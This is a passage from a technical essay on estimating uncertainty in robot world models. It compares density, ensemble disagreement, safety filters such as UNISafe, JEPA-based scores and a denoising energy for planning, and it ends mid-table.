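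The classifier's training loss doesn't guarantee this result, because adding a constant to every fᵢ for an image changes its energy score but not the loss. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is therefore a by-product of how these networks learn. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to widen the gap, using a large collection of other images as unfamiliar examples. This cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 3.3%, but a robot's designer rarely has a comparable collection of the unfamiliar situations the robot will meet.

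Density can also fail badly as a test for unfamiliar inputs, even though maximum-likelihood training does determine a model's density p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 test photographs needed 3.46 bits and pictures of house numbers only 2.39. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the density was higher for the unfamiliar house numbers by a factor with almost a thousand digits. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

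One reason to distrust density is that the densest point in a high-dimensional space can be very unusual. If LeWorldModel's 192-number representations followed a standard bell curve, as its training penalty encourages, nearly all of them would lie about √192 ≈ 14 units from the centre. The density at the centre would be about 10⁴¹ times that of a typical representation, yet practically no frame would have a representation near it. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low.

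Recent methods do better, mostly by using other signals. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares detectors on 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Alarm signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood under a diffusion model | 0.584 |
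| Typicality test | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error of a diffusion model | 0.817 |
| DUO | 0.897 |

Reconstruction error is the difference between an original image and the version a diffusion model recovers after noise is added. Javid and colleagues prove that even an ideal denoiser can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs better than familiar ones. In a simplified version of their example, all familiar data lie at −1 or +1, and the unfamiliar input lies at 0. Heavy noise makes the two familiar values nearly indistinguishable, so the denoiser outputs a value near their average, 0. The error is then about 1 for familiar data and close to 0 for the unfamiliar input.

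DUO adds a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. In the example, the ideal denoiser is most sensitive around 0, where a small change most alters which familiar value seems more likely. DUO combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error, with weights set using familiar images only. It still fails in some cases. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar set and celebrity faces as the unfamiliar one, it scored 0.544, hardly better than guessing.

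*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) contains the best recent test of energy models proper. Their large image generator assigns each image a single energy. Used as an alarm for unfamiliar images, this energy averaged an AUROC of 0.717 across four image sets, compared with 0.598 for the best of three diffusion models. It did well on photographs of plants and animals (0.904) but poorly on two sets of scenes (about 0.64 each). An average of 0.717 means that the familiar image had the higher energy in roughly 28% of comparisons with an unfamiliar one, too many for an agent that would have to rely on the alarm alone.

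### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better training won't cure these failures, because even the exact density of the data doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous.

A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it changes when one stretches the space. Suppose that, among recorded pushes, a speed of 1 centimetre per second has a density of 0.10 and a speed of 10 has a density of 0.05. The faster push then looks more anomalous. If an engineer records the logarithm of the speed instead, each density gets multiplied by the speed, giving 0.10 and 0.50. Now the slower push looks more anomalous, although the pushes and the information about them are the same. The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) is

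p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, whether a point counts as an anomaly shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of the data one uses. Density violates this principle. One change of coordinates makes every point equally dense, and others can produce almost any pattern of densities, including the original ranking in reverse. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder until its representations form a perfect bell curve therefore doesn't make density in that space a reliable way to detect anomalies.

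Their most concrete example uses pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The blacks spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the whites, so both have a density of about 0.001. A few pixels of one dark grey have a density of 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold flags only the grey ones.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose coordinates that make an alarm fail. Their result shows that density isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it may still do so in a particular representation. Another explanation for the house-number failure is that the trained model is flawed, because a perfect model would give unfamiliar images zero density if the sets of familiar and unfamiliar images didn't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise, however slight, makes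 the two sets overlap.

Ratios of densities avoid the problem, because both densities change by the same factor, which cancels. One such ratio compares an input's density under the data distribution with its density under a background distribution, which represents what anomalies might look like. Scores from noise-contrastive training already have this form, with the noise as the background. But someone has to choose the background, and that choice is a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, since according to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), recent theorems show that out-of-distribution detection is not generally learnable without assumptions about the distributions involved.

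### Asking several models

The main remedy is to train several models and see whether they agree. Each starts from different random weights. Where there are plenty of data, training pulls their predictions together. Elsewhere they are free to differ. Four models might give these chances of a fall:

| Situation | Forecasts | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy within models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
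| Familiar cup | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| New material, models differ | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| New material, models share an error | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The ensemble can tell the familiar cup from the new material when its members disagree, which a single forecast can't do. It gives no warning when all the members make the same mistake. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) stress this failure in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* and add that the disagreement among M models can never exceed ln M. Once the members contradict each other completely, an even less familiar input can't increase their disagreement.

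They also tested five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. The classifiers did not disagree systematically more on the house numbers, and their disagreement rose and fell with the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. They concluded that a system also needs a model of the inputs, p(x), to judge whether a case belongs to its domain. Such a model would cover cases where the classifiers share an error, but it brings back the dependence on coordinates, so p(x) can supplement the ensemble but cannot settle whether an input is unfamiliar.

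Energy models have an additional difficulty. Members trained separately can have different additive constants and different scales, so comparing their raw energies is meaningless.

| Model | Energy of "stays" | Energy of "falls" | β | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| B | 101 | 104 | 1 | 5% |
| C | 2 | 8 | ½ | 5% |
| D | 7 | 4 | 1 | 95% |

Models A, B and C make the same forecast and D contradicts them, but A and D assign the same energy to a fall, and B's energy is the outlier. Lee and colleagues observe that even within one network, energy magnitudes drift during training, because the likelihood gradient depends only on differences between energies. They add a penalty to keep the magnitudes bounded.

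Normalized probabilities and predictions can both be compared across ensemble members. If normalizing is too hard, one can compare energy differences between the same two outcomes after fitting β for each member. In joint-embedding models, the predictors also need to share an encoder, because two encoders trained separately may represent the same frame with completely different numbers. The predictors can be small. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* uses disagreement among lightweight predictors to estimate where a world model is reliable, then uses that estimate to guide both exploration and planning.

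In principle, Bayesian statistics offers something better than a handful of models, namely a probability for every possible setting θ of the network's weights:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ exp(−β E_θ(xᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ)) / Z_θ(xᵢ, aᵢ)

Statisticians call this posterior doubly intractable. Its own normalizer can't be computed, which is common in Bayesian work and rarely a problem, because standard sampling methods need only the ratio of the probabilities of two settings of θ, and the normalizer cancels from that ratio. But Z_θ changes with θ, so it doesn't cancel, and the ratio contains one such term for every recorded case. With 10,000 recorded pushes, an error of 0.001 in each ln Z can distort the ratio by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training a few models independently avoids this calculation but gives a much cruder estimate of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

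### From alarm to action

MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, shows the simplest way to use an uncertainty signal. It learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded data, using a learned world model, and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ u(x, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of it. With λ = 1, the agent prefers an action with a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 to one with a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3. If u is a large enough bound on the model's error, the penalized total can't overstate what the agent will achieve.

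In practice, MOPO's u was the largest noise level that any member of an ensemble predicted. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, classify this as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It penalizes tossing the coin that the robot has already tossed ten thousand times, but not an action for which the members predict different outcomes, each with little noise. Predicted noise may also be higher far from the training data, which would explain why such a penalty can still be useful.

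Other systems use the spread of predicted futures. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a robot controller that samples several futures from one world model and stops predicting after ten steps, or sooner if their variance exceeds the 90th percentile of the variance on the training data. Predictions therefore run longer for smooth motion than after a collision. Since all the samples come from one model, their spread mostly reflects randomness that the model has learned, and an unfamiliar object may not increase it.

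Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, use an ensemble to pre-train a world model called HAUWM on videos with no record of actions. The model predicts frames at random distances into the future, and an extra loss term encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After fine-tuning for control, HAUWM outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated tasks (MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk). Wan and colleagues call its uncertainty "horizon-calibrated", but making uncertainty grow with distance does not guarantee that it matches observed frequencies. Uncertainty should sometimes shrink with distance, since a marble dropped into a bowl is harder to locate after one second than after a minute.

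Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, comes closest to the kind of caution discussed here because it turns epistemic uncertainty into a constraint. It builds on an existing safety filter, which checks the actions proposed by a controller or human operator and replaces those that could lead to a failure. That filter learns about failures inside a world model, using recorded, labeled examples. However, the world model may wrongly predict a harmless outcome. In one demonstration, a simulated car drove into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would reappear in a safe place.

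UNISafe trains an ensemble to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. Each member outputs a Gaussian, and the system measures their disagreement as the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. This is the same subtraction as in the table of cups, but with Rényi entropy, a variant that has a simple formula for mixtures of Gaussians. Suppose two members predict positions 2 units apart. If each predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.69, its maximum for two equally wide Gaussians. If each predicts a standard deviation of 10, the disagreement is 0.005, because 2 units is negligible compared with the expected noise.

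The next step is to choose a threshold ε for the disagreement u, using held-out recordings. It is set so that, with a chosen probability, a new recording of the same kind will exceed it only in a small fraction of its steps. This limits false alarms, but gives no guarantee of catching unfamiliar situations. The filter then uses a combined safety margin:

margin = min(margin from known failures, κ(ε − u))

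The positive number κ puts the two margins on a common scale. A negative value counts as a failure, whether the model predicts an accident or the ensemble disagrees too much. The system learns inside the world model how close each situation would come to failure even if the robot acted as safely as possible from then on. If a proposed action would lead to a situation with too little margin, a learned fallback policy takes over.

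In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Plus density of the representation and action | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
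| Plus largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Plus variance of the members' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Plus ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had the highest rate of safe success, but not the lowest failure rate. Using the variance of the mean predictions led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. UNISafe's margin over simpler approaches was modest. A filter trained only on successful demonstrations reached 71% safe success, with 28% failures. Still, adding disagreement to the known failures cut the failure rate by a third. The filter based on predicted noise intervened about as often but helped less.

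A simpler task with a simulated car shows why the alarm should examine the whole step and not just its predicted result. Density estimates for the predicted representation alone distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 77%, and recognized only 56% of the cases in one of the two classes. Including the current representation and the action raised the balanced accuracy to 92%, close to the 94% achieved with ensemble disagreement. Seo and colleagues explain that world models tend to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions. Tian and colleagues' detectors failed on optimized plans for much the same reason.

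The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, after training it on 720 recordings, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter based only on the recorded failures. UNISafe assumes the robot starts in a safe and familiar situation, and its predictions can still be wrong for familiar steps. It also doesn't plan for the worst outcome that could happen by chance.

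This design doesn't require the main world model to have a normalizer. An energy-based planner could use the same kind of ensemble alongside its own planning objective, as long as the members predict in one shared representation space. But a planner that searches extensively tends to find plans on which all the members share an error, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Penalizing disagreement helped Tian and colleagues' planner on the Wall task, but more than a third of its plans still failed.

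## Getting uncertainty from joint-embedding predictors

UNISafe gets its uncertainty from extra networks that run alongside a world model. It would be cheaper to read uncertainty from the joint-embedding predictor itself. Even an ordinary predictor implies a crude probability distribution, since its latent distance amounts to a Gaussian with the same spread for every action. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, write this distance with a weight for each coordinate:

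C(a | g) = Σᵢ wᵢ (x̂ᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here x̂ is the predicted representation after the actions a, and g is the representation of the goal. A large weight on a coordinate means a narrow spread in that coordinate. *VJEPA* points out that training implies the same kind of Gaussian, because a predictor that minimizes squared error also maximizes the likelihood under a Gaussian with fixed variance.

Fixing the spread of a prediction by hand can change which action a planner chooses. Suppose a robot wants a cup to stop at a mark. A fast push would leave it 2 centimetres short, give or take 2 centimetres, and a slow push would leave it 1 centimetre short, give or take 0.2. Latent distance favours the slow push because its predicted stopping point is closer, but that push will almost certainly miss the mark. If the margins are standard deviations of normal distributions, the probability density at the mark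 is about 16,000 times higher for the fast push than for the slow one.

The Gaussian also has only one peak, at the mean of the possible futures, and that mean may resemble none of them. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent distinct outcomes.

Latent distance does work for planning in some worlds. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that matches representations and uses a penalty to make them Gaussian. It proves that LeJEPA recovers the world's underlying variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables are Gaussian and change by stationary steps with additive noise. If the transformation also preserves distances, planning in the representation space can be optimal. But additive noise usually has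 the same size in every state, whereas pushing an object near the edge of a table has a less certain result than pushing it in the middle.

### Density in a trained encoder

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas et al., 2025) argues that a JEPA learns the density of its training data without being designed to. The argument starts from the penalty against collapse, which in many JEPAs pushes the representations towards a Gaussian. Nearly all of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies at about the same distance from its centre, so the representations end up spread evenly over a sphere. To map unevenly distributed data onto that even spread, the encoder has to stretch crowded regions of the data and squeeze sparse ones.

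Suppose 90% of a one-dimensional dataset lies between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2. To spread the data evenly over an interval of length 1, the encoder needs a slope of 0.9 on the first interval and 0.1 on the second. The logarithms of these slopes differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which equals the difference in log-density between the two intervals.

With many dimensions, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of all the rates at which the encoder's outputs change with its inputs, and its singular values σₖ are the stretching factors along perpendicular directions. If no two inputs share a representation, then

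density of the representation = p(x) / (σ₁ σ₂ σ₃ ⋯)

The left side is the same everywhere if the representations are evenly spread, so p(x) must be proportional to the product of the singular values. The logarithm of that product is the JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σₖ log σₖ(x)

Balestriero and colleagues tested the score on data drawn from Gaussian mixtures, whose true density is known. The score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across 16 combinations of data dimension and sample size. More data usually raised the correlation, but not always. Going from 512 to 4,096 samples raised it from 0.64 to 0.90 for 64-dimensional data but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.76 for 256-dimensional data.

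The true density of real photographs is unknown, so the evidence for them is more impressionistic. Four pretrained encoders ranked the same kinds of images as the most and least likely in a class. Among birds, for example, flying birds scored high and seated birds scored low. Pictures of galaxies, which the encoders had not seen in training, scored much lower than ordinary photographs. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) found that 60% of the 25 lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10 were birds and 24% were aeroplanes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft.

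The formula recovers the density only if training has fully succeeded. It also runs into trouble when different inputs share a representation, because an even spread then constrains only their combined contribution. Suppose an encoder ignores colour, and 90% of cups are red and 10% blue. The even spread requires

0.9/σ_red + 0.1/σ_blue = 1

Stretching factors of 1.8 for red and 0.2 for blue satisfy this equation and rank the colours correctly. Factors of 0.95 for red and 1.9 for blue also satisfy it, but they make the rare blue cups look more likely than the red ones. This ambiguity matters especially for a JEPA because its encoder is supposed to drop details it can't predict.

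The more basic problem for a planner is that JEPA-SCORE estimates how common an input frame is, not how likely an outcome is after a given action. It also can't rate the frame that an action would lead to, because computing the Jacobian requires an actual frame and the planner has only a predicted representation. A robot could use the score to check whether its present surroundings are familiar, but density depends on the choice of coordinates, so it cannot define an anomaly by itself. The check also takes a lot of computation, since the Jacobian has almost 29 million entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a representation of 192 numbers. Park and Um use a randomized approximation that keeps only about ten of the largest singular values, which was enough to steer an image generator towards rare images.

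*LevyScore* also relies on Gaussian representations, but it measures how far a single representation deviates from the distribution seen in pretraining. A representation unusually close to the centre would be suspicious, as in a typicality test. The method needs neither the pretraining data nor labelled examples from the new task. On several datasets, discarding the images with the least confident scores made classifiers more accurate on the rest.

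In principle, a planner could also apply a test like this to predicted representations. But the test might miss some bad plans, since Tian and colleagues' planner found bad plans whose predicted endings looked ordinary. It might also miss unfamiliar scenes, because an encoder can give them ordinary representations.

### Surprise at what has already happened

Once the next frames arrive, a JEPA's prediction error measures how far they differ from its prediction. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used this error as a measure of surprise, a method borrowed from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The paper tested V-JEPA, a model trained on ordinary video, on pairs of clips that differed in one respect. In the impossible clip, for instance, a ball might roll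 behind a screen and never reappear. The model passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A smaller version did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether they need support. But on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting violations of colour constancy, solidity or collision. Controlling a robot arm requires getting solidity and collisions right. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the poor GRASP results are mostly due to the model's low frame rate.

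These scores are also somewhat generous. For every model they compared, the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the best result on each property. The test also provides a matching possible clip, but a robot watching a single stream of video doesn't have one and would need a threshold for surprise instead. For single clips, Garrido and colleagues found that the largest error worked better than the average. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the error frame by frame and found similar curves for possible and impossible clips, which makes judgments based on the average very sensitive to noise.

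A large prediction error doesn't mean that the model was wrong about the odds. Suppose a cup has a 50% chance of falling 75 centimetres, and the model correctly predicts its mean height, 37.5 centimetres below the table top. The squared error is then about 1,406 whether the cup falls or stays. If the chance of a fall is 4%, the mean is 3 centimetres below the table top, and the squared error is 9 when the cup stays and 5,184 when it falls. A large error can therefore come from chance or from the model's ignorance, and it is known only after the push, too late to save the cup. A robot might still use it as a signal to stop before pushing a second cup.

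### Predictors that learn a spread

VJEPA replaces the predicted point with a predicted distribution, for example a Gaussian whose mean and variance both come from the network. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the next representation plus a penalty that keeps the target encoder's output close to a fixed bell curve. For one coordinate with predicted mean m and variance v, the likelihood part is, up to a constant,

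(y − m)² / 2v + ½ ln v

A larger variance v reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term. If the mean squared error is 4, the average loss is lowest at v = 4. This loss is the logarithmic score, so training rewards a predicted spread that matches the actual spread of the errors, at least within the family of distributions the network can produce.

A planner doesn't always benefit from knowing the spread of its predictions. *VJEPA* proves that if the predicted distribution is Gaussian, its spread doesn't depend on the action, and the cost function is quadratic, then planning with the single most likely future gives the same action as planning with the whole distribution. This is because the expected squared distance from a goal is the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, and adding the same variance to every action doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change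 when the variance differs between actions. Suppose action A has a mean 1 unit from the goal and a variance of 0.1, while action B has a mean 0.5 units away and a variance of 2. B is better if the planner compares only the squared distances of the means (0.25 against 1), but A has the lower expected squared distance (1.1 against 2.25).

The paper's main experiment is a version of the "noisy TV" problem, named after a thought experiment about a curious agent that can't stop watching static. Each observation has 20 numbers, which mix a four-number signal with a distractor. The distractor drifts slowly, and the researcher can make it up to eight times stronger. The test measures how much of the signal's variance a linear readout can recover from each model's four-number representation. With the strongest distractor, the readout recovered 50% and 58% from two models trained to reproduce the observations.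 It recovered 87% from VJEPA, but 93% from an ordinary deterministic JEPA.

So the experiment supports predicting representations instead of raw observations, but it gives no reason to prefer a predicted distribution, because it tests whether models ignore noise, which a model can do even if its predicted variances are useless. The ICML 2026 version of *VJEPA* adds image benchmarks and a simulated running robot, where the reported advantage is again robustness to distractors.

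*VJEPA* also presents sampling from its distribution as an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute. But samples from a single network may still be similar even when the material is unfamiliar.

Two different models from November 2026 are called S-JEPA. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) presents the stochastic S-JEPA, which predicts the hidden parts of a photograph. Its predictor receives the visible patches and 128 random numbers, z, which represent whatever the visible patches don't determine. If a photograph shows a pavement and a parked car, the hidden part might contain a pedestrian or a fire hydrant, and different values of z can produce different completions.

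Two small networks supply the distribution of z. During training, one of them sees the hidden patches as well as the visible ones and proposes values of z that help the predictor. The other sees only the visible patches and has to anticipate those proposals. The loss is

‖actual representation − predicted representation‖² + weight × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the informed network's distribution is from the uninformed one's. Without this term, z could simply carry the answer. After training, only the uninformed network is needed. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers draw 50 values of z from it and compute the variance of the predictions for each patch.

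Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that VJEPA can't mark one image as more ambiguous than another, because it uses a fixed prior. This seems mistaken, because the fixed prior in VJEPA's published objective applies to the target encoder, and the spread of VJEPA's predictions can vary with the context.

The variance of stochastic S-JEPA correlates only weakly with the actual prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.33 across patches pooled from many images. Within single images it averaged 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them. The variance is therefore better at indicating that a patch is hard in general than at finding the patches with the largest errors in a given image, which a robot looking at a cluttered table would need to do.

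The predicted spreads were also too narrow, probably because the variance covers only the differences caused by z and leaves out the fixed noise that the model assumes around each prediction. Multiplying all the spreads by a single number cut a measure of calibration error from 0.18 to 0.07. This correction didn't require labels, because the predictions can be compared with the actual representations of the hidden patches. It matches the spreads to the typical size of the errors but, like temperature scaling, doesn't change how the predictions rank by uncertainty. Stochastic S-JEPA also doesn't model actions, so a planner couldn't use it without further work.

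*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread across predicted futures for planning. The paper's example is a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. A deterministic model trained mostly on kitchens with the fridge on the right will predict it there, even in a kitchen where it is on the left. The paper's model instead generates several possible future representations using flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples. It measures uncertainty as the variance across these samples, averaged over the coordinates. Since training gives each coordinate a variance of about 1 over the whole dataset, a value near 0 means a confident prediction, and a value near 1 means the prediction is little more specific than a description of frames in general.

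The planner then adds a bonus for plans with high variance. This makes sense when the goal is hidden, because a goal such as a fridge is most likely to be somewhere the robot can't yet predict. Success rates were up to 22% higher than with LeWorldModel. Near the edge of a table, the same bonus would draw the robot towards the pushes with the least certain results. Whoever chooses the sign of the bonus decides whether the planner uses the uncertainty estimate to seek uncertainty or avoid it.

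### Scoring a goal by denoising it

Hu and colleagues' score-based S-JEPA comes closest to an energy-based planner with a sound probabilistic meaning. They train the predictor by denoising score matching. It receives the current frames, a planned sequence of actions and a noisy version of the future representation, and has to output the clean one. For planning, they put the goal in the place of the future and use the same error as the energy:

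E(a | g) = Σ_τ λ_τ · average over ε of ‖ f(g_τ, τ | c, a) − g ‖²

g_τ = √ᾱ_τ g + √(1 − ᾱ_τ) ε

Here f is the trained predictor, c is the context of recent frames and actions, and ε is random noise. As the noise level τ rises from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_τ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so less of the goal g remains in g_τ. The weights λ_τ determine how much each level counts. If the planned actions could lead to the goal, they help the predictor restore it from the noise. If they couldn't, the predictor produces something else and the error is large.

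A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from latent distance. The goal is at 2. Action A leads to 2 or −2 with equal probability, and action B always leads to 0.5. The noise has the same scale as the positions, and the denoiser is assumed to be perfect.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
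| 1 | 0.27 | 2.25 |

Under very heavy noise, the noisy goal contains no information, so the denoiser's best output is the mean of the possible futures. That mean is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and each error is the squared distance from the mean to the goal. Latent distance is therefore the high-noise limit of the energy, and it favours B, which never reaches the goal. With less noise, the noisy goal is clearly closer to 2 than to −2. The output of the denoiser for A then approaches 2 and its error shrinks, while the denoiser for B still outputs 0.5.

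Adding up the errors over all noise levels gives a bound on the likelihood of the goal:

−log p(g | c, a) ≤ ½ ∫₀^∞ E_γ(a | g) dγ + C

Here E_γ is the error at a single noise level, and γ = ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) is the signal-to-noise ratio at that level. In the example, half the integral for A is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. For B the integral is infinite, which corresponds to a probability of zero.

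The constant C doesn't depend on the action, because the process that adds noise to the goal is the same for every action. This removes the problem that log Z(x, a) and the arbitrary offset of contrastive training caused when a planner compared actions. If the predictor is exact, the bound becomes an equality, and the action with the lowest total energy gives the goal the highest probability density. The sum also includes the high noise levels, which provide the relative weights of separate groups of outcomes.

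The theorem doesn't fully cover the planner that Hu and colleagues use, which computes the energy at only two noise levels, 500 and 800, with one random draw at each. On CALVIN, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the planner's ranking of candidate plans had a correlation of 0.97 with a ranking based on 16 levels and four draws. Hu and colleagues haven't made that comparison on their other tasks. With an imperfect predictor, the bound may also be looser for some actions than for others, which could change how the actions rank. An agent told to keep breakages below 1% couldn't use the planner's score to check whether a plan meets that limit, because the score isn't a probability.

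Denoising alone also doesn't make the energy depend on the actions, because at low noise levels the predictor can recover the clean target from the noisy one without using them. Hu and colleagues therefore train the network to output the clean target and draw half of its training examples from roughly the noisiest third of the levels. On Push-T, they ran random action sequences in the simulator and compared each sequence's energy with the final distance from the goal. The correlation was 0.95 with this method, but only between 0.06 and 0.25 for a network trained the common way, to predict the noise at evenly chosen levels.

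### The two-door experiment

To test the method when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, Hu and colleagues modified the Wall task so that the wall has two door slots that look the same. In each episode, one slot is open and the other blocks the agent, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The goal is just beyond the wall, halfway between the slots. Of the states the agent can be sure of reaching, the one that looks most like the goal is directly opposite it on the near side of the wall, where the agent is stuck.

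For each of 50 starting situations, they drew 300 random action sequences and ran each one with either door open. About 6% of the sequences reached the goal with one of the doors open. The energy was lower for a sequence that could reach the goal than for one that couldn't in 96% of comparisons. The figure was 71% for the same predictor read at the high-noise limit and 68% for DINO-WM, which was trained on the same data and used latent distance.

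As a result, the agent reached the goal in 86% of the 50 situations when it planned with the energy, compared with 42% when it used the same predictor at the high-noise limit and 38% when it used DINO-WM. In 24 of the 31 failures with DINO-WM, the agent ended up against the wall opposite the goal, just as action B ends at 0.5 in the example.

Hu and colleagues then varied the odds, training five predictors for each setting.

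| Chance that the upper slot is the open one | Success with latent distance | Success with the energy | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 76% | 88% | 12 |
| 70% | 56% | 87% | 31 |
| 50% | 42% | 86% | 44 |

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the two columns use the same trained networks and the lead disappears when the outcome is certain. The 86% success rate with even odds also shows that the task is forgiving, since an agent that committed to one slot would find it open only half the time. The planner gets three rounds, so an agent that runs into a closed door can presumably try the other one.

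The advantage extends beyond this toy problem. On CALVIN, an agent planning with the energy completed 46% of 1,011 tasks from a picture of the goal, compared with 32% for the same predictor at the high-noise limit. The lead was 22 percentage points on the third of the tasks where the predictor's sampled futures differed most, and 4 points on the third where they differed least. On a real robot arm, planning with the energy succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for an ordinary predictor with latent distance. The arm also stayed still in all ten trials where the object in the goal picture was missing from the table, because no plan's energy fell below the threshold for acting.

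Extensive search can exploit this energy too. Hu and colleagues applied their formula to a navigation model trained by others, and measured how far the planned path strayed from the true one. One round of search gave an error of 1.12. Three rounds raised it to 1.31, and refining the plan by gradients raised it to 1.52. The error rose because the search moved to actions unlike those in the training data, where the energy was low for reasons unrelated to the goal. Adding a penalty for unusual actions reduced these errors to 1.08 and 1.10. The energy is also uninformative about goals beyond the predictor's training horizon. A predictor trained to predict half a second ahead ranked the demonstrated action no better than chance when the goal was two seconds away.

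Even when the energy works as intended, it only ranks actions by how likely they are to reach the goal, which is different from risk aversion. The two-door task can't test for risk aversion because its failures are all about equally bad. A simple penalty on variance would do worse there. In the one-dimensional example, it would penalize A, which succeeds half the time, and favour B, which is certain to fail. Suppose instead that one slot has a closed door behind it half the time, and the other has an open pit half the time. The agent is equally likely to reach the goal through either slot, so a correct energy for the goal is the same for both. To prefer the slot with the door, the agent would also have to score falling into the pit and give that score some weight.

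## Risk-averse choice with and without probabilities

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from one end of a table to the other. It can carry the cup, which always works but has a penalty of 0.2 for the extra time, or slide it along the edge, which has a penalty of 0 if the cup stays on the table and 10 if it falls. For sliding, the world model assigns an energy of 0 to the cup staying on the table and 3 to it falling. With β = 1, the normalizer is 1 + e⁻³ ≈ 1.05 and the chance of a fall is 4.7%. The right choice depends on how much weight the robot gives to that chance.

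### Five rules for weighing a bad outcome

In the table, c(y) is the cost of outcome y and P(y) its probability.

| Rule | Definition | Value for sliding | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
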